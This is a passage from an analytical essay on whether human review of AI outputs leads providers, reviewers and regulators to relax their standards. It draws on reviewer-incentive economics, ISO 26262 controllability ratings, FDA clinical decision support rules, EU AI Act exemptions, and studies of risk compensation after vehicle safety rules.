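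The evidence on accuracy is much weaker. The one-point gap between the 75% and 85% groups could easily be chance (p = 0.52). Dell'Acqua's headline finding, that recruiters did worse with the better AI, depends on a ten-point score that combines each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it. The group with the weaker AI scored 7.37 and the group with the better AI scored 7.16, with a p-value of 0.05 or 0.06 depending on the controls. Ethan Mollick goes further in a passage quoted in *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024), writing that recruiters with the good AI did worse than those with no AI, but Dell'Acqua's table shows that they did slightly better.

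Collins doubts that the accuracy result would replicate, but is more confident in the results on time and effort. Collins also notes that the instructions differed in tone. They described one AI as having performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, and the other as having performed "well" and made "some". The wording may have mattered more than the percentages. If so, a provider or employer could keep reviewers alert by describing a good system more cautiously, without making it worse.

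His main objection is that the recruiters given the 85%-accurate AI would have done better to accept all its recommendations. They were right only 74% of the time, so they overruled correct advice more often than wrong advice. It isn't clear that paying more attention would have helped them on this task.

Between the two middle rows, the AI's accuracy rises by ten points, but the recruiters' decisions do not measurably improve. A customer who judged the product only by those decisions would have had no reason to pay the provider more for the better version.

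Reviewers may lose skill as well as attention. Bauer (2026), in *Three Ceilings*, cites a study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) of four Polish endoscopy centres. Doctors there found precancerous growths in 28.4% of the colonoscopies they performed without AI before they began using it routinely, and in 22.4% of those they performed without it afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may explain the decline. But if the doctors did lose skill, a catch rate measured when a hospital first installs a system may overstate how many errors reviewers catch a few years later.

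### Why it costs more to catch rarer errors

Recruiters who spend less time when their AI is better may be responding sensibly to their incentives. An experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026) illustrates this, although its reviewer was an AI model. Checking every line of a draft took 27 minutes and each undetected error meant 10 hours lost, so a full check saved time on average only if more than 4.5% of drafts had an error. Below that rate, even a reviewer who only wanted to minimize total time would stop checking every line. The model did check more when the researchers told it that errors were more common.

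Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton business school, showed in 2025 that paying reviewers for a full check becomes very expensive as errors become rare. They call this the human-AI contracting paradox. In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026), Yin, Su and Li derive Bastani and Cachon's result as a special case.

Suppose an employer can't see how hard a reviewer works and pays a reward R for every correct output. The system errs with probability p. Effort affects the reward only when the system has erred, so a little more effort raises the expected reward by Rp times the improvement in the catch rate. In the simplest version of the model, effort e equals the catch rate and costs the reviewer e²/2. The reviewer then chooses e = Rp, so an employer who wants a catch rate of e must offer R = e/p.

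Getting a reviewer to catch 80% of errors takes a reward of 16 per output when the system errs 5% of the time, 80 when it errs 1% of the time and 800 when it errs 0.1% of the time. The reviewer's effort costs only 0.32. The reviewer earns nearly all of the money for outputs that the AI got right by itself.

Fines would be cheaper. At an error rate of 1%, a fine of 80 for each missed error gives the same incentive and costs the reviewer only 0.16 per output on average. But Yin and colleagues assume that pay can't go below zero, and few employees would accept a fine 250 times as large as the effort it is meant to encourage. Professional liability is a little like a fine, but its penalty would also have to grow as errors became rarer.

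Yin and colleagues also show that more complex payment schemes have the same problem. Their theorem covers any scheme that rewards correct outputs and depends only on which outputs are correct, including random spot checks, bonuses for high overall accuracy and comparisons with a second reviewer. Under all such schemes, the pay needed to sustain a given level of effort grows without limit as p approaches zero. The theorem's minimum for this pay depends on the logarithm of 1/p, so it grows more slowly than a simple reward. When the error rate falls from 1% to 0.01%, the minimum doubles for a risk-neutral reviewer, while the simple reward rises a hundredfold.

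### Planting errors to keep reviewers alert

Yin and colleagues propose planting errors as a remedy. On a small random share of tasks, the employer makes the AI give a wrong answer and pays the reviewer a bonus for correcting it. The reviewer can't tell which tasks these are without checking, so has to check the rest as well. If 5% of tasks contain a planted error and the bonus is 16, the reviewer in the simple model chooses a catch rate of 80%. The employer then pays an average of 0.64 per task, however rare the real errors are, compared with about 80 under the simple reward when the error rate is 1%.

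Planted errors can expose a reviewer who isn't checking the outputs. A spot check can't, because most of the outputs it samples are already correct, so a reviewer who did nothing passes. Planted errors would also measure the share of errors reviewers catch, which a provider or regulator would otherwise have to guess.

The mathematics assumes that reviewers are rational, alike and unable to recognise the planted cases. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing errors that people have already corrected, because these look natural. Their experiments, on survey and protein data, assume that reviewers follow the effort formula, so they don't test whether the scheme works on people. In a hospital, if the radiologist missed a planted finding, someone would have to withdraw it before it affected a patient. The hospital would probably also need the software company's help to insert the findings.

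Providers could also make failures easier to predict. In its summary of Bastani and Cachon's work, the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative recommends systems that are predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others, so that people know where to look for errors. A provider could invest in this without changing the overall error rate, for example by having a scan-reading system flag the images on which it is least reliable.

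### When a less reliable system is safer

If an employer doesn't raise the reward as the system improves, the reviewer's effort falls. With the reward fixed at 10, the simple model gives these results:

| System's error rate | Catch rate | Errors that get through, per 1,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 0 |
| 8% | 80% | 16 |
| 5% | 50% | 25 |
| 2% | 20% | 16 |
| 1% | 10% | 9 |

As the system's error rate falls from 10% to 5%, the combined result of system and reviewer gets worse. Below 5%, it improves again because the error rate falls faster than the reviewer's attention. Dell'Acqua's own model produces the same pattern.

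An organisation choosing between the systems with error rates of 10% and 5% would therefore be safer with the 10% system. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) analysed this kind of choice in *The allocation of decision authority to human and artificial intelligence*. In their model, a more reliable AI gives the person less reason to make an effort, so an organisation that needs that effort may prefer a less reliable AI. The Wharton summary lists choosing a less reliable AI as one option for companies that face the contracting paradox, along with delaying adoption or dropping the reviewer.

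This complicates the hypothesis, because here a company chooses lower reliability for the sake of safety, and researchers who measured only the system's error rate would mistake that choice for neglect. A software vendor faces a different decision, since it mainly saves its own money by skimping on testing, while the organisation in the model bears the consequences of the final errors.

There is also little evidence that the strategy works. Dell'Acqua's recruiters made about equally good decisions with either imperfect AI, and the 85% accurate AI alone would have done better than both groups. The table assumes that a reviewer who tries hard enough catches every error, which makes the less reliable system look better than it would in practice. If full effort caught only 60% of errors, the system with a 10% error rate would let through 40 errors per 1,000 cases, more than in any row above.

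### How provider and reviewer can both cut back

A hospital's radiologist may have less reason to be careful than the software company. The company's reputation, and perhaps its liability, depends on errors across every hospital that uses the product. The radiologist sees only occasional single errors, and usually earns the same salary whether or not they catch them.

Radiologists who know the system's error rate partly make up for a decline in its quality. In the table, when the error rate rises from 2% to 5%, 9 more errors per 1,000 get through. If radiologists had caught a constant 20% of errors, the increase would have been 24. This protects patients, but Obidzinski and Oytana found that it also gives a liable provider less reason to maintain quality.

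The outcome is worse if radiologists judge the system by its past record. Suppose a scan reader has had an error rate of 1% for years, and radiologists have come to catch only 10% of its errors, as in the last row of the table. The provider believes they catch 80% and cuts its testing on a new version, whose error rate rises to 5%. The provider expects 10 errors per 1,000 scans to get through, hardly more than the 9 that did before, but 45 get through because radiologists still catch only 10%.

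None of the experiments observed a provider, so they can't show whether real providers overestimate reviewers in this way. They do make the part about the radiologists plausible. The radiologists would also be slow to correct the mistake, because at that level of attention the number of errors they notice would rise only from one to five per 1,000 scans.

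## Standards and laws that ask less of a system when a person supervises it

A developer that relies on a human reviewer usually has to guess how many errors that person will catch. Some standards and laws in effect replace this guess with an assumption that a person will step in, and so require less of the system. Their text alone can't show that developers then do less, because a developer may exceed the minimum to avoid lawsuits or satisfy customers.

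### The driver's part in ISO 26262

ISO 26262 is a voluntary international standard for electronic systems in road vehicles. It covers malfunctions, such as a steering controller failing on a motorway. It mostly excludes errors made by systems that are working as designed, such as a camera misreading a faded lane marking, so it covers only some of the ways an AI system can go wrong. The part on hazard analysis, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), is due for revision.

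Engineers who follow the standard rate each hazard on three scales, which Brewer, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Functional Safety Assessment Of a Generic Automated Lane Centering System*, explain in a report for NHTSA, the US road safety agency:

- Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (injuries that are fatal or may be).
- Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and measures how likely the vehicle is to be in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous.
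- Controllability runs from C0 to C3 and measures how well the driver, or anyone else involved, could avoid the harm by reacting in time.

Together the ratings give a required integrity level, from A (the least demanding) to D (the most). Minor hazards get no letter and need only ordinary quality management. For a malfunction with the highest severity and exposure, S3 and E4, the level depends entirely on controllability:

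| Can people avoid the harm? | Class | Required level |
|---|---|---|
| With difficulty or not at all | C3 | D |
| Normally | C2 | C |
| Simply | C1 | B |

The severity of the possible injuries and the exposure are the same in every row.

The level in the standard's full table can be found by adding the three class numbers: 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives no letter. One step of controllability therefore counts as much as one step of severity. For example, a potentially fatal malfunction that drivers can simply control gets level B, and so does one with the same exposure that nobody can control but that causes only light or moderate injuries.

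Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs*, by two engineers at the software company QNX, gives numbers for the controllability classes. In C2, at least 90% of drivers or other road users can usually avoid harm. Neighbouring classes differ by a factor of ten, which implies about 99% for C1. These are in effect catch rates, far higher than the 34% that physicians managed in Chanda and colleagues' study, though a driver who feels the car pull sideways has an easier task than a doctor looking for a wrong diagnosis.

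The engineers add that the standard doesn't specify which drivers make up the 90%, or how often "usually" is. It leaves much of the judgment about how well drivers will cope to the carmaker and its suppliers, which save money when the level is lower. In *Controllability in a highly automated driving context* (2020), a University of York blog post, automotive safety engineer Helen Monkhouse describes these assessments as subjective and recalls many lively debates with colleagues about whether a driver could prevent a given accident.

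Without a driver, the credit mostly disappears. For the most serious hazards, this raises the requirement from level B or C to level D. The QNX engineers conclude that every safety-related part would then need level D, but that is an overstatement, because the standard's table assigns at most B to an uncontrollable malfunction that can cause only moderate injuries.

### What a lower level saves the maker

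The level determines how rigorous a supplier's development work must be, according to Aptiv's *What Is Automotive Functional Safety?*, an explainer from a car parts company. It can also affect how much backup equipment the car needs. Brewer and colleagues rated five hazards of a generic lane-centring system, which steers continuously to keep the car in its lane. These are their ratings for a Level 2 system, one that controls both steering and speed while the driver supervises:

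| Hazard | Attentive driver | Inattentive driver |
|---|---|---|
| System steers too little and the car leaves its lane | B | D |
| System switches off without warning | B | D |
| Driver and system hand over control badly | B | D |
| System interferes with other vehicle systems | B | D |
| System steers too much and the car leaves its lane | D | D |

An attentive driver lowers the level for four of the five hazards from D to B. The exception is the hazard in which the system actively steers the car out of its lane. The analysis puts no limit on how hard the system can steer, so presumably even an attentive driver might not correct it in time.

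A lane-centring system that detects a fault can switch off if an attentive driver is ready to take over. Two controllers that check each other may be enough for this, because any disagreement between them triggers the shutdown. If nobody is ready, the system has to keep steering after the first fault. That can take three controllers, so that two can outvote a faulty one. The system also needs a second way to turn the car if the power steering fails, such as braking the wheels on one side. Brewer and colleagues list a design without backup steering as generally suitable for an attentive driver, but they would first require detailed analysis and validation for an inattentive one.

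In this example, the maker saves mainly by doing less to keep the system working after a fault. It still has to guard against faults that make the car steer too much, because that hazard stays at level D.

A company can also inherit another's assumption that the driver is attentive. Brewer and colleagues rated ordinary power steering and brakes assuming that an attentive driver would respond to any malfunction. If a supplier built power steering to those ratings and a carmaker then added automation that left the driver little to do, the car would need more backup than the supplier had planned for. Their report warns designers not to let these interactions "fall through the cracks".

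### When the driver stops paying attention

The lower level makes sense only if the driver is watching the road. Brewer and colleagues cite simulator studies in which drivers who had spent less than an hour with automation took 0.8 to 1.5 seconds longer to brake than when driving manually. Other studies suggest that drivers need about 10 seconds to refocus on the road, during which a car travelling at 110 km/h covers about 300 metres.

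The report therefore treats inattention as foreseeable misuse, which a maker has to plan for. It advises makers to presume that the driver is not engaged unless a reliable mechanism verifies that they are. A maker would then have to pay for monitoring to get credit for the driver's supervision, and the monitor would need its own safety assessment. A crude monitor might not be enough. American locomotives have devices that cut the throttle and apply the brakes if the train driver ignores a prompt, but train drivers can learn to reset them by habit, even in a light sleep. Brewer and colleagues suggest that car drivers could do the same if the car checks only for force on the steering wheel.

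Applied this way, the standard could count against the hypothesis. In 2018 Brewer and colleagues observed that many lane-centring systems switched themselves off so often that drivers apparently didn't trust them to go far alone. In one magazine's test of several luxury cars, the systems disengaged at least once per mile on average. A more reliable system gives drivers more reason to look away, which makes its remaining failures harder to control. The required level should therefore rise as the product improves, because the old rating assumed more attentive drivers.

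The report is one team's analysis of generic designs. NHTSA didn't adopt it as a requirement, and it contains no data on what carmakers built. Aircraft certification similarly asks less of a system when the pilot is expected to respond to its failures, but pilots didn't respond as assumed on the Boeing 737 MAX.

### The US exemption for clinical decision support

In American medical law, the credit can take a product out of device regulation altogether. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded some software that advises clinicians from the legal definition of a medical device. Such software needs no clearance or approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it goes on sale. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the four criteria, all of which the software must meet:

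1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals from laboratory tests and sensors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional, or gives one recommendations, about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. Its purpose includes letting the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them.

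Only the last two criteria take human review into account. Software that gives the same advice directly to patients is a device. Under the first criterion, software that analyses scans is also a device, however carefully a radiologist checks its output. A program that proposes a diagnosis using only the radiologist's own findings may avoid regulation.

The FDA recommends that makers meet the fourth criterion by describing in plain language how they developed the algorithm, what data they used and how the software performed in validation studies. This gives makers some reason to run such studies, but the guidance isn't binding, and the FDA doesn't review exempt software before sale. Software can also qualify regardless of what share of its errors doctors catch, because the criterion concerns what the software is intended to let them do.

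Showing doctors the basis for a recommendation may not be enough to keep them from accepting a wrong one. In a study by Chanda and colleagues, doctors gave up correct answers more often when they thought a citation supported the system's wrong answer.

### What the FDA changed in January 2026

The FDA issued new guidance on 6 January 2026, without asking for public comment, and replaced it with another version on 29 January. The main change concerns software that gives a single recommendation rather than a list of options. The 2022 guidance treated such software as a device. The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

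Such software is still legally a device. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the FDA can therefore withdraw the concession if it needs to. The law firm Covington notes that the FDA hasn't defined when a single recommendation is "clinically appropriate", so developers have to make that judgment first.

The FDA treats some risk scores in the same way. The 2022 text classed as a device any software that gave a risk score for a specific disease. The FDA's new examples of software it will not regulate include a tool that predicts cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The FDA still fully regulates a tool that predicts such an event in the next 24 hours.

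The guidance on time-critical software changed more in wording than in effect. The FDA used to exclude this software under the third criterion and now relies mainly on the fourth, because a doctor in an emergency is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice. The FDA also argues that automation bias increases under time pressure. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, another law firm's commentary, objects that doctors make urgent decisions all the time and that the FDA's only citation for automation bias is a 2004 aeronautics article. The criticism of the citation is fair, but more recent experiments support the general concern. Chanda and colleagues' study didn't test urgent decisions, however.

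The FDA also seems to expect companies to disclose less detail about how their software works. Gonzalez and Newberger see this as good for companies with complex or proprietary algorithms. But they question whether the agency has to some extent put innovation ahead of patient safety, and they think risk scores and likely diagnoses that nobody has properly validated could harm patients.

This comes close to the hypothesis, because regulators now check some systems less on the expectation that doctors will do more of the checking. It isn't evidence that developers validate less. Researchers could test the hypothesis by comparing the error rates of tools that benefit from the new policy with those of time-critical tools, which the FDA regulates much as before. They would need error rates from before and after January 2026, and would have to allow for developers who redesigned a product to qualify.

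### Legal tests that turn on human involvement

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A bank that lets software reject loan applications on its own needs one of the article's exceptions, such as the applicant's explicit consent. If a loan officer genuinely makes the decision, the restriction doesn't apply. This gives the bank a reason to add a person, and the least expensive way to do that is to have someone approve whatever the software decides.

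In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having a person make the final decision. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, it ruled that a credit score can itself be the automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. Article 22 can therefore apply to the company that produces the score, even though the lender has the final say. Avoiding Article 22 doesn't directly lower any accuracy standard, though, so it probably affects system safety less than the car standard or the FDA exemption does.

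Article 6(3) of the AI Act lets a provider exempt a system from the high-risk class, even if it is for a listed use such as hiring, when the system does not materially influence the outcome of decisions. The provider makes this assessment itself. The exemption removes the high-risk duties, including those on accuracy and risk management, so a provider could gain a lot if human review were enough to qualify.

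The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, rule that out. The use decides the class, and adding a person doesn't change the use. Human involvement counts only as evidence that the system has one of four minor roles:

- a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by the grade applied for
- improving the result of finished human work, such as flagging contradictions in it
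- detecting patterns or deviations in past human decisions, such as a teacher's grading, without replacing or influencing the original assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- a preparatory task, such as finding the legal provisions relevant to a benefits claim

A system that profiles people never qualifies for the lighter requirements. A provider also cannot qualify by splitting a high-risk system into modules that look harmless, because the European Commission would assess the modules together.

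Human review helps a system qualify for the exemption only in the third role, and the draft sets demanding conditions. The review must be "meaningful and comprehensive" and take account of what went into the original assessment. A person must also have completed that assessment before the system compares it with earlier decisions. The reviewer can therefore compare the system's output with an independent human judgment, unlike a radiologist who sees the software's draft first.

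The Commission and the FDA also take opposite views of how much a reviewer changes the influence of a specific recommendation. In the draft, the Commission treats a system that gives a specific recommendation about an individual case as playing a decisive role, so its task can't be preparatory. In the United States, software that gives a doctor a single recommendation can now avoid device regulation if the doctor is able to review that recommendation. The two policies mostly cover different products, since Article 6(3) isn't available for AI that is high-risk under the Annex I product laws, which include those on medical devices.

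The guidelines are not binding, and the European Commission acknowledges that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. There is also no record yet of how providers use the exemption, because the duties for these uses don't start until December 2027.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City has applied a similar test for longer. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has required employers to obtain independent bias audits of automated hiring tools (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025, *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*). But the law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces discretionary decision-making. Under the city's rules, this roughly means that the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that treats the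 score as one factor among several can decide that it needs no audit.

Student investigators for *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and the required notices to applicants from 13. An outsider can't tell whether the rest used no such tool, decided that theirs was out of scope, or broke the law. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) cites this research as evidence that the law has had limited effect because employers decide whether it applies to them. One would expect these counts if many employers used the discretion test to stay outside the law, but the counts don't prove that they did.

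Even a completed audit may reveal little about the tool. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules don't specify whether the auditor should examine the tool alone or the whole decision process. If the auditor examines the whole process, a biased tool could pass because recruiters correct for its bias, and the vendor would have less reason to fix it. The audits also measure only bias between groups, so they wouldn't necessarily detect a tool that is equally inaccurate for every group. The evidence here concerns the employers who deploy these tools, and no one measured whether vendors spent less on tools that customers could describe as advisory.

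### The case for giving credit

A person who can intervene reduces risk, and a rule that ignored this would waste effort. Aptiv gives the example of a speedometer that shows zero from the moment the car starts. The driver can easily notice the fault and then drive more cautiously or have the car towed, so ordinary quality management is enough. The money needed to make the speedometer as dependable as the brakes would probably save more lives if spent on the brakes.

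The same argument applies to much medical software. The FDA's examples of exempt functions include allergy warnings and reminders about overdue tests. If each of these needed a full device review, some developers would give up, and doctors would have to rely on memory. Covington makes a related point about the old rule on single recommendations, which seemed to require a list of options even when only one was clinically appropriate and listing others would not improve safety.

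When a rule gives a large credit for supervision, a small error in estimating how often the person prevents harm can greatly change how many system failures the rule allows. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a rule aims for one harmful event per million hours. The system can fail 10 times per million hours if people prevent harm in 90% of failures, and 100 times if they prevent it in 99%.

| Assumed catch rate | Failures allowed per million hours | Actual catch rate | Harmful events per million hours |
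|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 81% | 1.9 |
| 99% | 100 | 90% | 10 |

In both rows the actual catch rate is nine percentage points below the assumed one, but harm nearly doubles in the first and rises tenfold in the second. ISO 26262's levels don't correspond exactly to failure rates like these, but the same problem arises whenever engineers classify a C2 hazard as C1.

The credit is therefore easiest to defend when the failure is obvious and the person has time to react. The broken speedometer meets both conditions. A cardiovascular risk score that is half what it should be may leave the doctor time to react, but it can look plausible even when the doctor can see the inputs and the method.

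## Vehicle safety rules: how far behaviour offset the gains

For fifty years, researchers have tested whether drivers take less care in safer cars. They compare how many deaths and injuries a seat belt law or a new kind of brake was expected to prevent with how many it did prevent. Nearly all of this work is about drivers, so it bears on AI providers only by analogy. The history of American car regulation includes some evidence about manufacturers, who are a closer parallel to AI providers.

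### Peltzman's claim that drivers cancelled out the rules

In the mid to late 1960s the US government required new cars to have seat belts for every occupant, an energy-absorbing steering column, a penetration-resistant windscreen, a dual braking system and a padded instrument panel, according to *Regulation* (2023), a book chapter from the Fraser Institute, a free-market think tank. Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would have been about 20% higher without these features.

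In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), the economist Sam Peltzman concluded that the rules had not lowered the death rate, because two effects offset virtually all of the gains. By his account, some buyers would have wanted the safety features without any law, and drivers who had them drove more dangerously.

*Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety* (Vrolix, 2006), a literature review, describes Peltzman's method. Using American data from 1947 to 1972, Peltzman estimated how the death rate before regulation depended on alcohol, young drivers, speed, the cost of an accident, income and a time trend. He then projected that relationship forward to predict the death rate without the rules. The actual rate was no lower than the predicted one. Deaths had shifted from people in cars to pedestrians and motorcyclists, and accidents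 that only damaged property had increased.

Peltzman explained this as a rational choice. Drivers trade safety against what he called driving intensity, which includes speed and thrills. In a safer car, any given speed is less likely to kill the driver, so drivers choose more intensity. This theory predicts some offset but not how much, so the claim that the offset was complete depends entirely on the statistics. Peltzman's *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), a second version of the work from the same year, is more cautious about behaviour, calling the evidence "broadly consistent with some increase in driver risk-taking".

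The weak point is the projection. Suppose (with invented numbers) that the model projects 50,000 deaths without the rules, when there would have been 56,000. If 50,000 people die with the rules in place, the rules have saved 6,000 lives, but comparing actual deaths with the projection shows no effect.

Joksch and Peltzman (1976) debated the projection soon after it appeared, in *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study*. Joksch rebuilt the equations and found them unstable, which would make them useless for prediction. He also argued that Peltzman had chosen some variables arbitrarily and left out important ones. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, argued from data Peltzman hadn't considered that the standards did reduce deaths. The shift in deaths towards motorcyclists is also weak evidence about car drivers, because Americans bought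 far more motorcycles in those years and more riders would have died anyway.

Peltzman published replies to both critics, but later estimates mostly contradicted his findings. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated the basic model with richer data and found little or no offset. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some offset. According to Vrolix, they extended the data to 1981 and added car weight and the shares of driving on rural roads and motorways. Deaths among pedestrians and cyclists seemed to rise with regulation, but by much less than the number of lives saved inside cars. Crandall and Graham concluded that the engineering gains far outweighed the change in behaviour.

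### Defining the offset

The offset can be written as a share of the expected gain:

offset share = 1 − (observed gain ÷ expected gain)

If a device is expected to cut deaths by 20% but cuts them by 15%, the offset is 25% of the expected reduction. An offset of 100% means the device achieved nothing, and a higher figure means it did harm. The definition follows a formula in Science Serving Society's *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991), a book chapter by Leonard Evans, a researcher at General Motors.

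The chapter describes an experiment on private roads in which drivers waited at a junction and chose the last moment at which they would pull out in front of an oncoming car. The experimenters could reduce the waiting car's acceleration. At full power, the car would have had half a second more to spare in the same gap, but drivers accepted gaps that were 0.37 seconds shorter, which used up 74% of the extra margin.

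At painted pedestrian crossings, the offset appears to exceed 100%. Over five years, drivers hit 177 people on 400 painted crossings and 31 on 400 unpainted ones. More people used the painted crossings, but after adjusting for use, the rate there was still about twice as high. Evans suggests that the paint made pedestrians feel secure but did not make drivers more careful.

An offset share measures only the gap between a forecast and a result. Riskier behaviour can cause that gap, but so can a forecast that was too high.

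### Seat belt laws

A driver's seat belt doesn't protect pedestrians or cyclists. If belts make people drive more dangerously, more pedestrians and cyclists should die as more drivers wear belts. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, looked for this effect in data from all 50 American states and Washington, DC, between 1983 and 1997.

Simply comparing places by belt use is misleading, because people are more likely to buckle up where the roads are dangerous. In Cohen and Einav's data, places with higher belt use at first appeared to have more deaths both inside and outside cars. They then compared each state with itself over time, using only the changes in belt use that seat belt laws could explain. They could do this because every state except New Hampshire passed such a law during the period, at different dates. In this comparison, people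 in cars died less often when belt use rose, and deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists showed no significant change.

Cohen and Einav estimated that raising national belt use from 68% to 90% would save between 1,500 and 3,000 lives a year, while the road safety agency NHTSA expected 5,536. They attribute this 46% to 73% shortfall to NHTSA's measure of belt use, which relied on drivers in fatal crashes rather than on roadside counts. Deaths outside the car did not clearly rise, so there is little reason to think that riskier driving offset the expected gains.

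One of Cohen and Einav's results did point the other way. In one version of their analysis, deaths outside cars were about 9% higher where police could stop a driver merely for not wearing a belt. The effect disappeared in another version, and they left it unexplained. In *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022) repeated the analysis with data up to 2019. These stricter laws reduced deaths among people in cars by 5% to 9%, and the rise in deaths outside cars was no longer statistically significant. However, when they gave more weight to populous states, three of four versions showed more deaths outside cars after a state moved from a weaker law to a stricter one.

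A small offset is therefore still possible. Vrolix also reports that Harvey and Durbin studied Britain's 1983 belt law and found 23% fewer casualties among car drivers, but about 8% more deaths among pedestrians and 13% more among cyclists. They did not rule out other causes. Even so, the British and American studies of belt laws since 1983 give little support to Peltzman's claim of a complete offset.

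### Anti-lock brakes and airbags

Anti-lock brakes stop the wheels from locking, so a driver can still steer while braking hard. One analysis of German crashes predicted that fitting them to every car would prevent 10% to 15% of severe crashes. The best test of how drivers respond to them took place in Munich, where researchers randomly assigned taxi drivers to cars with or without the new brakes. Random assignment matters because careful drivers might otherwise choose the safer cars.

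*Improved safety through improved technical measures*, by Aschenbrenner and Biehl, reports the trial, which collected accident data from 1981 to 1983 and observed driving in 1985 and 1986. The two groups had about the same number of accidents. According to Vrolix, drivers with anti-lock brakes went faster, took bends more sharply, kept to their lane less accurately and had more near-misses. The offset was about 100% for accident numbers but probably smaller for harm, because the accidents that the brakes seemed to cause were less severe than those they prevented, according to Evans's chapter.

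Taxi drivers may not be typical, because they spend all day in their cars and earn more by driving faster. In an experiment by NHTSA, volunteers drove instrumented cars for a month with anti-lock brakes and a month without, and the type of brake made no significant difference to how they drove. Yet NHTSA noted in a separate study that a rise in single-vehicle crashes in the United States almost completely offset the advantage of cars with anti-lock brakes.

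This could have causes other than recklessness. Evans's *Antilock Brake Systems and Risk of Different Types of Crashes in Traffic* compared seven General Motors models that had no anti-lock brakes in 1991 and had them as standard in 1992. On wet roads, the newer cars were 32% less likely to run into the car in front but 30% more likely to be hit from behind. The increase may have nothing to do with how their drivers behaved, since a car that stops sooner gives the car behind less time to react. Some drivers may also have used the brakes badly. TRL, a British transport research laboratory, found more accidents among women and older men who drove cars with anti-lock brakes, even when they knew how the system worked. It suggested that younger men might be physically better able to operate the brakes as intended.

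The evidence on airbags is weaker. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, followed 1,307 drivers in Washington State from 1992 to 1996, including 271 who switched to a car with an airbag. Neither airbags nor anti-lock brakes had a statistically significant effect on collisions or injuries. Winston and colleagues took this as a sign that drivers had used the extra safety to make faster trips.

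That reading is too strong. Their estimate is that airbags reduce the risk of injury by 20%, with a standard error of 25 percentage points, so the data are consistent with anything from a 70% reduction to a 30% increase. The sample contained only 16 accidents with an evident injury or worse. They also give two figures for the expected reduction in injuries. The main text says that engineers expected airbags to reduce injuries by 20% and deaths by up to 40%, while a footnote uses 40% for injuries. If the footnote is right, behaviour offset half the expected gain, but if the main text is right, it offset none of it. And if airbags encouraged aggressive driving, there should be more collisions, but they estimate fewer (though this too could be chance).

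Other researchers found that insurance claims for injuries rose after car models adopted airbags. Harless and Hoffer point out that riskier drivers might have chosen those cars. Winston and colleagues found instead that the more safety-conscious drivers in Washington State bought airbags. In either case, a comparison of cars with and without airbags partly measures differences between their buyers.

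### Why drivers offset some devices more than others

The table puts the estimates on the same scale. The forecasts and results don't always cover the same kind of accident, so the shares are rough.

| Change | Expected gain | Observed gain | Offset share |
|---|---|---|---|
| US design standards, Peltzman's estimate | Deaths about 17% lower | None | About 100% |
| US design standards, Crandall and Graham's estimate | Fewer deaths in cars | Large net saving | Above 0%, well below 100% |
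| Belt use rising from 68% to 90% | 5,536 lives a year | 1,500 to 3,000 | 46% to 73%, mostly a difference in measurement |
| Anti-lock brakes in Munich taxis | 10% to 15% fewer severe crashes | No fewer accidents | About 100% of accidents, less of the harm |
| Airbags in Washington State | 20% or 40% fewer injuries | 20%, very uncertain | 0% or 50%, very uncertain |
| Faster acceleration at a junction | 0.50 seconds of margin | 0.13 seconds | 74% |

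According to Vrolix, the researcher Rune Elvik expects drivers to offset a safety measure more when they easily notice it, when it prevents accidents rather than injuries, and when they gain by changing their behaviour. James Hedlund, another safety researcher, adds that they must be free to make that change.

Anti-lock brakes meet all of these conditions. A driver can feel the difference in a hard stop, and can then brake later or follow more closely. In Oslo, taxis with anti-lock brakes stayed 2.2 seconds behind the vehicle ahead, compared with 2.8 seconds for taxis without them. An airbag gives no such feedback until there is a crash. Steel beams inside car doors are the least likely to change how people drive, because most drivers don't know about them.

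Seat belts are harder to classify, because drivers notice them but can't use them to stop sooner or corner faster. In a Dutch experiment that Vrolix describes, people who didn't normally wear a belt drove faster when the researchers made them wear one. Evans's chapter cites a track study that found no such change. Perhaps feeling safer changes how some people drive, but too little to show up reliably in national death counts.

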